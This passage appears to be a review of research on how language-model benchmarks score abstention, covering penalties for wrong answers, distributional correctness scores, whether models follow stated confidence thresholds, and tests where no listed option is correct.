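Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a metric that treats abstention as failure leads them to favour changes that make models answer confidently when unsure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies the argument to four more benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining: MMLU and HellaSwag (multiple choice), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A developer who used these scores to decide which model to release would favour guessing even without training on the tests.

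To illustrate the incentive, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table gives scores per 100 questions without and with this check, using a prompt that mentioned no scoring rule.

| Model | L = 0, without → with | L = 1, without → with |
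|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy and raises every score that subtracts wrong answers. Based on these figures, the check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

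The experiment shows which choice would improve a score, but not which one developers make. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes a related limitation, which is that Kalai and colleagues attribute false statements to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing but do not separate the two empirically. OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was 2 points less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. The newer model made about a third as many errors, so accuracy on that one test evidently did not decide the release. The incentive to guess is real, but nobody has shown how much it contributes to false statements.

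Users also have reason to object to guessing, because a model's wrong answer can mislead them, whereas a student's wrong guess in an exam just loses the student a mark. Users usually cannot tell whether an answer was 95 percent or 30 percent likely to be right. People reading the score cannot tell either, because a lucky guess earns the same credit as an answer the model knew.

### Scoring all the probabilities

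A respondent could divide an answer among several options instead of choosing one or none. *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which people had a financial incentive and could spread their answers according to how sure they were. Women then scored higher than men, so forcing a single choice had affected the comparison.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a measure of this kind for language models, the distributional correctness score. The tester adds "I don't know" to the list of options and records the probability that the model gives to each one. If p_c is the probability of the correct option, P_W the total for the wrong options and p_idk the probability of "I don't know", the score in its basic form is

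(p_c − P_W) × (1 − p_idk).

The score runs from −1, for complete confidence in wrong options, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one. Complete confidence in "I don't know" scores 0. Suppose two models both assign 40 percent confidence to the correct option. The first puts 59 percent on wrong options and 1 percent on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21 percent on wrong options and 39 percent on "I don't know", and scores 0.12.

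Most of that difference comes from subtracting the wrong options. Without the second factor, the scores would be −0.19 and 0.19. That factor pulls the more cautious model's score towards zero, so moving probability from the right option to "I don't know" counts against a model twice, once in each factor.

Burns tested six fairly small models on 12 benchmarks. On half of them, every model's average was negative. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its ordinary accuracy was 68 percent. Such accuracy would look respectable on a leaderboard, but the models often spread probability over wrong options.

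Burns acknowledges that the measure does not reward honest probabilities. Suppose a question has two options and a model believes one of them is 60 percent likely to be right. The model can expect a score of 0.04 if it reports 60 and 40 percent, but 0.2 if it claims to be certain of the likelier option. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting one's actual beliefs. Burns argues that factual questions have definite answers, so the aim should be to prefer abstention to confident error rather than to obtain accurate probabilities. That is a defensible way to grade a finished model, but a model trained to maximise the score would learn to exaggerate its confidence whenever it was more than half sure.

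### One penalty cannot fit every use

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm the answer could do. A wrong expansion of an acronym is a nuisance, while a wrong load limit for an elevator could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues give both examples and add that overstating the limit on a capacity sign is worse than making small mistakes while helping a student study. A student who wants ideas for revision might accept a threshold of 0.3, while an engineer might want 0.99, which corresponds to a penalty of 99. Burns likewise leaves the weights for right and wrong answers to the evaluator, because they depend on the use.

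Kalai and colleagues reply that the evaluator should state the scoring rule in the prompt. A prompt might say that correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 percent likely to be right. Another might say that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of the paper, describes the aim as a model that says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below a target that can change with the context.

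Telling the model the scoring rule largely removes the conflict between the two camps. With L stated as 0, the test is an openly forced choice and measures what the model knows, while with L stated as 3 or 9, the same questions measure whether it can abstain when unsure. Whether models follow such instructions has to be tested, but a model that guesses when told that L is 0 is doing what the tester asked.

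This reply is limited because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with no stated rule is closer to ordinary use. The model then has to judge for itself that a question about an elevator's limit calls for more caution than one about an acronym.

Testers could also require an answer and a probability for every question, and apply the penalty afterwards. Che and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for training, in which the model always reports its confidence and the system abstains only once it is in use, when that confidence is too low. Testers would still see the best guess that defenders of forced choice want, and each user could set a threshold. But like Chow's rule, this approach depends on accurate probabilities.

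### When the question may be flawed

Both sides mostly assume that the question has a correct answer. The proof that guessing beats abstaining under binary grading assumes that the grader will accept at least one answer. But no rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 30, so a question asking for its side lengths has no correct answer. If the grader accounts for this, "5 and 6" scores 0 under binary grading and −L when wrong answers are penalized, so guessing can never beat abstaining.

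The grader usually doesn't know that the question contains an error. If the area of 30 is a misprint for 24, the key still lists "4 and 6", and the model does best by working out what the author probably meant. Its answer then reflects skill at inferring intentions, which is useful but isn't the geometry knowledge the question was supposed to test. Forced choice can also lead models to do different tasks, because one may repair the question while another tries to solve it as written. In this case, it also hides a model's ability to notice the error.

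An error penalty makes abstention more attractive when a question looks doubtful. Suppose a model thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a question is flawed, and is 90 percent sure of its answer if the question is sound. Its chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just under the threshold of 0.75 for L = 3. Neither doubt alone would have made it abstain. But abstaining scores 0 whether the problem is in the question or in the model's knowledge.

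An evaluator who knows which questions are flawed can treat "this question is flawed" as one more possible answer and score it like the others, giving 1 when it is true and −L when it is false. Chow's rule then applies as before. The model should claim a flaw if that is the most probable answer and its probability is above t, and abstain if no answer reaches t.

A large penalty increases the damage from flawed questions if the evaluator does not know which ones are flawed. Suppose 5 of 100 answer keys are wrong, and a model answers all 100 questions correctly. It gets 95 points with no penalty, 90 with L = 1, 80 with L = 3 and 50 with L = 9. A less capable model that answered only 60 questions, all correctly and all with valid keys, would get 60 points at every penalty and outscore the first model at L = 9. Budescu and Bar-Hillel listed robustness to the quirks of individual questions among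 the advantages of simply counting correct answers, and that advantage is substantial for a benchmark with unchecked keys.

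## Do models abstain more when they are told what an error costs?

A model that follows a stated scoring rule should guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often as the penalty rises. Researchers who tested this found anything from a clear response to none. Small changes in prompt wording often mattered more than the size of the penalty.

### Four frontier models at four thresholds

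In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, adding a scoring rule to each. The rules used confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At 0.75, for example, the prompt told the model to abstain if its answer was less than 75 percent likely to be correct, and offered 75 percent credit for abstaining. At 0, it told the model never to abstain.

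With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Their scores also improved when the prompt stated the rule. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

The table gives scores per 100 questions with the rule stated. Where there are two figures, the second is the score with the previous section's consistency check, in which the model answers twice and compares the answers. The last two columns give the scores without the check, as quoted in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026).

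| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 | −5 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 | −31 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 | −17 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 | −20 | −101 |

A model that never answered would score 0 in every column. All four models scored below that at penalties of 3 and 9. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the three lower penalties and the lowest at 9.

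The scores also set an upper limit on the share of answers that were correct. At a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro still got 71 questions in 100 right, as many as when it had to guess. Its score of −150 would then mean about 25 wrong answers, so 74 percent of its answers were correct. If it got fewer than 71 right, the percentage was lower. The same calculation gives upper limits of 71 to 74 percent for the other three models. All four models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or the threshold may have had too little effect on whether they answered. We cannot tell which from the scores.

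### Why the consistency check won

When the prompt contained no rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy because it replaced some correct answers with abstentions. But it removed more wrong answers than correct ones, so it raised scores that subtract points for errors. It raised scores for the same reason when the prompt stated a penalty.

Its advantage at a penalty of 0 comes instead from a change to the check. Because the prompt forbids abstaining, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. A developer who knows the rule could reasonably make the same change, but it means that the version that won at a penalty of 0 was not the one that had lost on plain accuracy. Stating the rule mainly lets a system switch between the two versions depending on the penalty.

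Two of the models also scored higher with the check alone than with the stated rule alone. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 28 with only the check and 18 with only the rule, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 52 and 46. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same with either approach.

### Penalties that change almost nothing

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models hardly responded to penalties for wrong answers. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, and raised the stated penalty as high as 100. At that level, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence did not change. Adding an instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain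 made a negligible difference.

The RiskEval test uses a prompt that is harder to follow than the one Kalai and colleagues used. It gives the points for each outcome but not the confidence threshold for answering, so the model has to calculate it. The prompt also asks for the model's "best answer", which may encourage it to answer regardless of the penalty.

The reward for abstaining can matter more than the penalty for an error. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. After each abstention they made the model give its best guess, to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. In their basic scheme, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which exceeds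 0.4 when p is above 0.7. The thresholds below are calculated in the same way.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if p exceeds | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had no notable effect. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but the model still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right, even though a correct answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 40. The large reward seems to have acted as a cue for caution rather than leading the model to calculate which choice would score higher.

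Models can also be too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They told models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But when GPT-4o was 80 percent confident in an answer, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46 percent. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of the questions at a threshold of 10 percent. A random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so the model had no reason to abstain at that threshold.

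One possible reason is that abstaining in this test meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more attractive than giving up. With the same prompt, another model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained on fewer than 5 percent of the questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. Kumaran and colleagues then had a different model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100 percent. Gemma's later results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold when the wording is favourable, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to an ordinary prompt.

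The same study gives good evidence that abstention depends on confidence. GPT-4o's confidence, measured before it had the option to abstain, predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty or topic of the question did. The team also changed the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma. Its abstention rate was 66.5 percent when they lowered confidence and 7.0 percent when they raised it. So models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain and still apply a stated threshold badly.

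According to Moon's summary of a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, frontier models refused more often as penalties grew but did not maximise their expected reward. They chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps.

### One line that raises abstention from 20 to 91 percent

Moon, an independent researcher, set out three requirements for following a threshold. The model must treat abstaining as an available reply, compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and act on a usable estimate of that probability. A model can meet only the first requirement, and it then abstains often without following the threshold.

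Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four fully open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each model, Moon tested one checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies), one from training on preferences between replies, and the released version. Half of the 1,000 questions came from PopQA and half from TriviaQA. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average percentage of abstentions.

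| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention by 71 percentage points. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it.

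Abstention was already at 93 percent with the line, which left little room for an increase. But it did not rise without the line either, where there was plenty of room. In four other open models that abstained on 38 to 66 percent of the questions with the line, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

The line names abstention as a possible reply and rules out long answers. Its effect seems to come from naming abstention. The 0.75 threshold with an instruction to reply in a few words produced 9 percent abstention, while an instruction to say "I don't know" when the model doesn't know, with no threshold, produced 55 percent. Two paraphrases of the 0.75 rule produced 35 and 10 percent.

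Zong and colleagues found the same sensitivity on PopQA. When they told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70 percent of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29 percent and Llama-3-8B 0.2 percent. Without the instruction, all three had answered at least 96 percent. The instruction led GPT-5 mini to withhold 88 percent of its wrong answers, but also 53 percent of its right ones.

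### Decisions that contradict each other

Nobody can directly observe the probability a model assigns to its answer, so Moon used a check that does not require it. A model following the rule declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 only if it considers its answer less than 50 percent likely to be right, so it should also decline that question at every higher threshold. A model that declines at 0.5 but answers at 0.9 cannot be following the rule, unless the stated threshold changed the model's estimate.

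Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on an average of 13.5 percent of the questions, ranging from 1.4 percent for one version of OLMo 2 to 40.1 percent for the released OLMo 3. Some reversals may be noise. Passing the check proves little, because a model that always answers or always abstains passes it perfectly.

With the line, reversals were rare because the checkpoints declined nearly every question at every threshold. That would be consistent with the rule if they believed that almost all their answers were less than 50 percent likely to be right. Such beliefs would be too pessimistic, since by calibrating the models' own assessments of their answers, Moon could pick out a subset containing 46 percent of the questions, on which 71 percent of the forced answers were correct.

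### Giving the model the probability

A model might fail only because it cannot judge how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed the model its earlier answer to each of 50 questions, with a stated probability that the answer was correct, such as 80 percent. Moon also gave the model the threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80 percent, the model should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9.

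Moon measured how much a model's tendency to answer rose when the threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5. The score is the rise in cases where the rule required a different decision at the two thresholds, minus the rise in cases where it required the same decision. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Poor self-knowledge therefore cannot fully explain the low average, although Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability.

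The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt described an unnamed quiz question instead of giving the real question and answer. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions. But when these two models had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points. A model that can apply a threshold to a given number may not apply it when answering a question.

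### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can instead apply the threshold afterwards, using the confidence collected with each answer, as described in the previous section. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers kept, but it may not improve the score.

Wang and colleagues applied this rule to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, it improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano gained the most, from −0.69 to −0.004 on a scale that divides each score by 1 + L. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but fail to use it. The results on this exam give that conclusion little support, because stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by 47 to 85 percentage points on average. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51 percent, while the threshold was at least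 91 percent, so the rule must have withheld most of its answers. Its score was close to the 0 that a model gets by never answering, and none of the ten models scored above 0. The evidence for the rule is stronger on GPQA, where it raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.25 to 0.32 across all penalties.

Moon measured confidence differently. It had the model answer every question, then showed it each answer in a fresh chat and asked whether the answer was true. It used the probability the model assigned to "true" as the model's confidence. The raw probabilities were too high, so Moon corrected them using questions with known answers.

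| Threshold | Answered, with the "I abstain" line | Correct | Answered, external threshold | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The external threshold lowers coverage and raises accuracy, as intended, while the models' own decisions barely change. At 0.5, the threshold scored about 13 more points per 100 questions than the "I abstain" line. There was no clear difference at 0.75, and at 0.9 the threshold scored about 6 more points.

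These results make the method look better than it is, because Moon made the correction with answers to the same set of questions. At 0.75, the external threshold scored below a policy of never answering when the correction was based on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA. A tester using the method needs labelled questions that resemble those in the actual test.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

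Moon also trained the released OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model learned to answer only when its corrected confidence was above the threshold, but it was inconsistent at thresholds it had not seen. It answered 31 percent of the questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1 percent, but this rose to at least 93 percent when Moon added an instruction to keep the reply to a few words.

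Training on four thresholds instead of two removed most of the contradictions. The model then answered 64 percent of questions at 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75. But at thresholds it had not seen, the questions it chose to answer still fit the intended rule no better than the rule for a neighbouring threshold, and the instruction to be brief still made it answer 93 percent. Moon's attempt to train OLMo 3 to state accurate confidence failed more clearly, with two of the three trained versions giving "29 percent" as their confidence for nearly every answer.

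This result comes from one training method on one small model. The two-threshold version of the method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score rose from −5 to 9 points per 100 questions at the unseen threshold of 0.75.

### What a high abstention rate can hide

Moon compared the four released small models with the frontier models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a checked subset of SimpleQA. At a penalty of 3, the small models scored between −36 and −247 per 100 questions, while the frontier models had scored between −5 and −31 on the full set. Both groups would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The frontier models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but none of the small models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

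Model size may not be the whole reason, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and other fairly capable models abstained at about the same rate regardless of the stated scoring rule. The wording of their prompts may have contributed, although Kalai and colleagues got similar performance in a small test that stated penalties for errors instead of rewards for abstaining. The frontier models in these experiments date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

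The best of the small models, OLMo 3, scored −36 at a penalty of 3, close to GPT-5's −31. It avoided heavy losses by abstaining on 88 percent of the questions, but all 24 of the answers it gave were wrong, so it showed no ability to pick the questions it could answer. The larger OLMo 2 32B scored 33 points per 100 on Moon's trivia questions at the same penalty because it answered more questions correctly, even though its abstention did not rise with the threshold.

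The measured abstention rate also depends on the grading method. In Moon's main prompt format, the language model that graded the replies classed about 20 percent as abstentions, but in more than a third of those, the abstention was not in the first sentence. A program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" counted almost no abstentions for OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

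A high abstention rate shows only that a model often withholds answers under a particular prompt and grader. To test whether the model responds to the stated penalty for errors, a tester has to ask the same questions at two or more thresholds and check whether it abstains more when the penalty is higher. To test whether it abstains on the right questions, the tester also has to make it answer the ones it declined.

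## What do models do when none of the listed options is correct?

A model that abstains too rarely may be misjudging what it knows. Testers can largely rule that out by taking a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly, deleting the correct option and asking again. For example, a question might ask for the sides of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24. Testers delete "4 and 6" from the options and check whether the model rejects the remaining options or picks one of them.

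### Checking that no correct option remains

Deleting the option in the answer key can leave another correct answer on the list. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, started from 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The key is "1:04", meaning 1 to 4, but the list also contains "15:60", which is the same ratio, so a model that picks "15:60" after the deletion is right. A wrong key causes a similar problem, because the deletion then removes a wrong answer and leaves the correct one.

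Kim and Jung had ChatGPT and Gemini screen the questions, then reviewed the suspect ones themselves. They dropped 72 questions that might have had a second correct option and 47 whose answer key looked wrong, which left 1,118. GPT-5 picked one of the remaining options on 17.5 percent of the questions before this filtering and 11.6 percent after it. The number of such selections fell from about 216 to about 130, so roughly 40 percent of its apparent failures came from the 119 dropped questions.

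Questions without exact answers are harder to filter. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give the example of a question about the name for an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but once that option is removed, "an embryo", the stage just before, becomes defensible.

### Two wrong options and an instruction to pick one

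Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, developed an early form of the test that later researchers built on. Their simplest questions are sums, such as 59 + 63, with two wrong options and the instruction to reply only with A or B. A reply passes if it points out that neither option is correct or gives the real answer, 122. One version of the prompt warns that the answer may not be among the options, another gives no hint, and a third tells the model that it must choose A or B.

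GPT-4o got every sum right when the correct option was present, but when both options were wrong, it declined to pick one less than 1 percent of the time, even with the warning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 99 percent of the time with the warning and almost never without it. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked an option even when the choices for a sum were random nouns such as "elephant".

People do this too. In a quiz with 50 participants, the average score on ordinary sums was 26.5 out of 27, but 14 people spotted none of the three sums without a correct option. (The paper's other counts for these three questions don't quite add up.)

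These models could add, so ignorance doesn't explain the failures. But replying "122" breaks the instruction to reply only with A or B, so the test measures obedience as much as judgment. When Góral and colleagues dropped that instruction in one comparison, the pass rate without a hint rose from 9 to 84 percent.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues had tried a fairer version of this test a few months earlier, in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024). They used only knowledge questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, replaced the correct option with meaningless text, and told the model that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply on about 60 percent of the questions and GPT-4o mini on about 33 percent.

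Their explanation is that a model picks the least incorrect option without necessarily considering the others wrong. Some direct evidence supports this. They took MMLU questions that Llama 3 70B had answered correctly as multiple choice and asked it about each wrong option separately. It accepted 58 percent of these wrong options as correct.

### Questions the model had solved every time

Kim and Jung also let models abstain. In the prompt, they offered 4 points for a correct answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one and gave 0 for the reply ABSTAIN. They also instructed the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and each took the test three times. The table gives average percentages.

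| Model | Accuracy with the full list | Wrong selections after deletion | Wrong selections on questions solved three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

The last column separates ignorance from a failure to reject the list. A model that never knew the answer cannot notice that it is missing, so Kim and Jung looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three runs with the full list. Ignorance is unlikely to explain wrong selections on these questions. They accounted for about 110 of GPT-5's 130 wrong selections per run and a little over half of GPT-4.1-nano's, so ignorance explains a larger share of GPT-4.1-nano's errors than of GPT-5's. The last column is a poor basis for ranking models because each model has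 its own set of solved questions.

The separation is also imperfect because a list of options can help a model find the right answer. A model that makes a small error and gets 1.6 may still pick 1.581 from the full list every time, and the question then counts as solved.

GPT-5-mini can pick a wrong option even after calculating the correct answer. One question asks for the sum of an infinite series. With the full list of options, the model calculated 1.58198 and chose 1.581. After 1.581 was deleted, it calculated the same value and chose 1.618 as the closest option.

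The other question, about graphs, is equivalent to asking how many guests a party needs to guarantee that three of them all know each other or that two are strangers. The answer is 3, since three guests either all know each other or include a pair who don't. After the deletion, GPT-5-mini worked this out and remarked that 3 was not on the list. It then changed the question to fit the list and picked 6, which is the answer to a better-known puzzle that asks for three mutual strangers instead of two.

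Mathematics probably makes it easier to notice that the correct answer is missing, because a model can calculate the answer first and then look for it among the options. On 340 MMLU questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini selected a wrong option 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent in mathematics. Even on the questions it had solved every time, the rate was 42.2 percent. The two sets also differ in difficulty and number of options, so the subject may not explain the whole gap.

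### The size of the penalty and the wording of the instruction

Kim and Jung tested six models with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. They also varied the instruction while keeping the penalty at 1. One prompt gave only the scoring rule and told the model to maximise its expected score, another told it to abstain if unsure, and the main one told it to abstain if no choice was correct. The table shows the percentage of wrong selections on solved questions for three of the models.

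| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruction, penalty 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.2 | 46.8 |
| Main instruction, penalty 1 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 45.5 |
| Main instruction, penalty 2 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 46.4 |
| Scoring rule only, penalty 1 | 23.5 | 31.2 | 75.7 |
| "If you are unsure", penalty 1 | 21.5 | 32.5 | 65.0 |

Changing the penalty moved no model's rate by more than 1.5 points. Telling models that there might be no correct choice lowered the rate by 8 to 30 points compared with giving them the scoring rule alone.

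The penalties were too small to test well whether models respond to penalties. Since a correct answer earns 4 points, penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 set confidence thresholds of only 1/9, 1/5 and 1/3. A model that gives every option zero probability of being right should abstain at all three penalties, and a model that gives one option a 40 percent probability should answer at all three. Only a model whose highest probability falls between 1/9 and 1/3 has a reason to switch from answering to abstaining as the penalty rises. A penalty of 36 would have been a much stronger test because it sets the threshold at 0.9.

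### Is the closest option a reasonable answer?

A student who calculates 1.582 in an ordinary exam and cannot find it among the options would sensibly pick the nearest value. Exam instructions imply that one option is correct, so a mismatch probably comes from a slip, a misprint or different rounding. In the series question, the exact value of 1.58198 rounds to 1.582, but the keyed answer is 1.581, so a model that required an exact match would have rejected it. Under Kim and Jung's main scoring rule, the nearest option is worth picking if it has more than a 1 in 5 chance of being the keyed answer.

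This is a good defence of the models that Góral and colleagues told to reply only with A or B. It also helps explain why Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31 percent of its solved questions when the prompt mentioned only the score, but on 9 percent when the prompt mentioned that every option might be wrong. Much of the behaviour seems to come from the usual assumption that one of the options listed in an exam question is correct.

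The defence is weaker for the selections that remain, because the main instruction removes that assumption and specifies what to reply when no choice is correct. The nine models in the main test still selected a wrong option on 9 to 46 percent of the questions they had solved every time. GPT-5-mini gave both of its replies under this instruction. 1.58198 does not round to 1.618, and in the party question the model had written that the right answer was not on the list.

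### Printing "none of the above"

Testers can instead replace the correct option with "none of the above", making that the correct answer. Tam and colleagues did this with MMLU questions for 28 models, and scores fell by 30 to 50 percent. DeepSeek-V3's score dropped from 90.8 to 65.7 percent. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, scores hardly changed, so the option's presence alone did not cause the drop. Students also find such questions harder. In one study that Tam and colleagues cite, students averaged 61 percent on ordinary questions and 42 percent when "none of the above" was correct.

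Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, suggest that models learn from real exams that a "none of the others" option is common but seldom correct. When they made it the correct answer on MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 66 to 9 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. A model that merely lacked knowledge would not do that badly, so it must have been avoiding the option. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, fell only from 89 to 65 percent.

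Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on 68 medical questions that a clinician had checked after the change. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and by 38 for Llama-3.3-70B. They interpret these drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That may be part of the explanation, but a model can also work out the right treatment and then choose the closest one on the list.

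How often models choose "none of the above" when it is correct depends heavily on how tempting the wrong options are. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose it on 93 to 100 percent of lists of random wrong options. With each question's own wrong options, the figure was 79 to 88 percent on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and only 7 to 37 percent on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

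### Pooling the options of several questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) merges the options of several questions on the same passage or topic into one shuffled list. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, five questions with four options each make a list of 20. The model must match each question to an option and may use each option only once.

The increase from 4 options to 20 was meant mainly to make old tests harder. It lowers the chance of a correct blind guess from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20, and a model can no longer find the answer just by ruling out three options written for the same question. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell only from 96 to 92 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 70 to 47 percent. The smaller model had evidently found many of its correct answers by elimination, which is a further reason not to equate a correct multiple-choice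 answer with knowledge.

To test abstention, Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions and told the model to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing. For comparison, they asked the same questions as ordinary multiple choice, once with a similar instruction and once with "None of these answers is correct" as an option. The table shows the percentage of questions with missing answers that models answered anyway.

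| Model | Pooled list | Ordinary list, instruction | Ordinary list, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28 | 17 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70 | 30 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88 | 57 | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99 | 78 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 98 | 46 |

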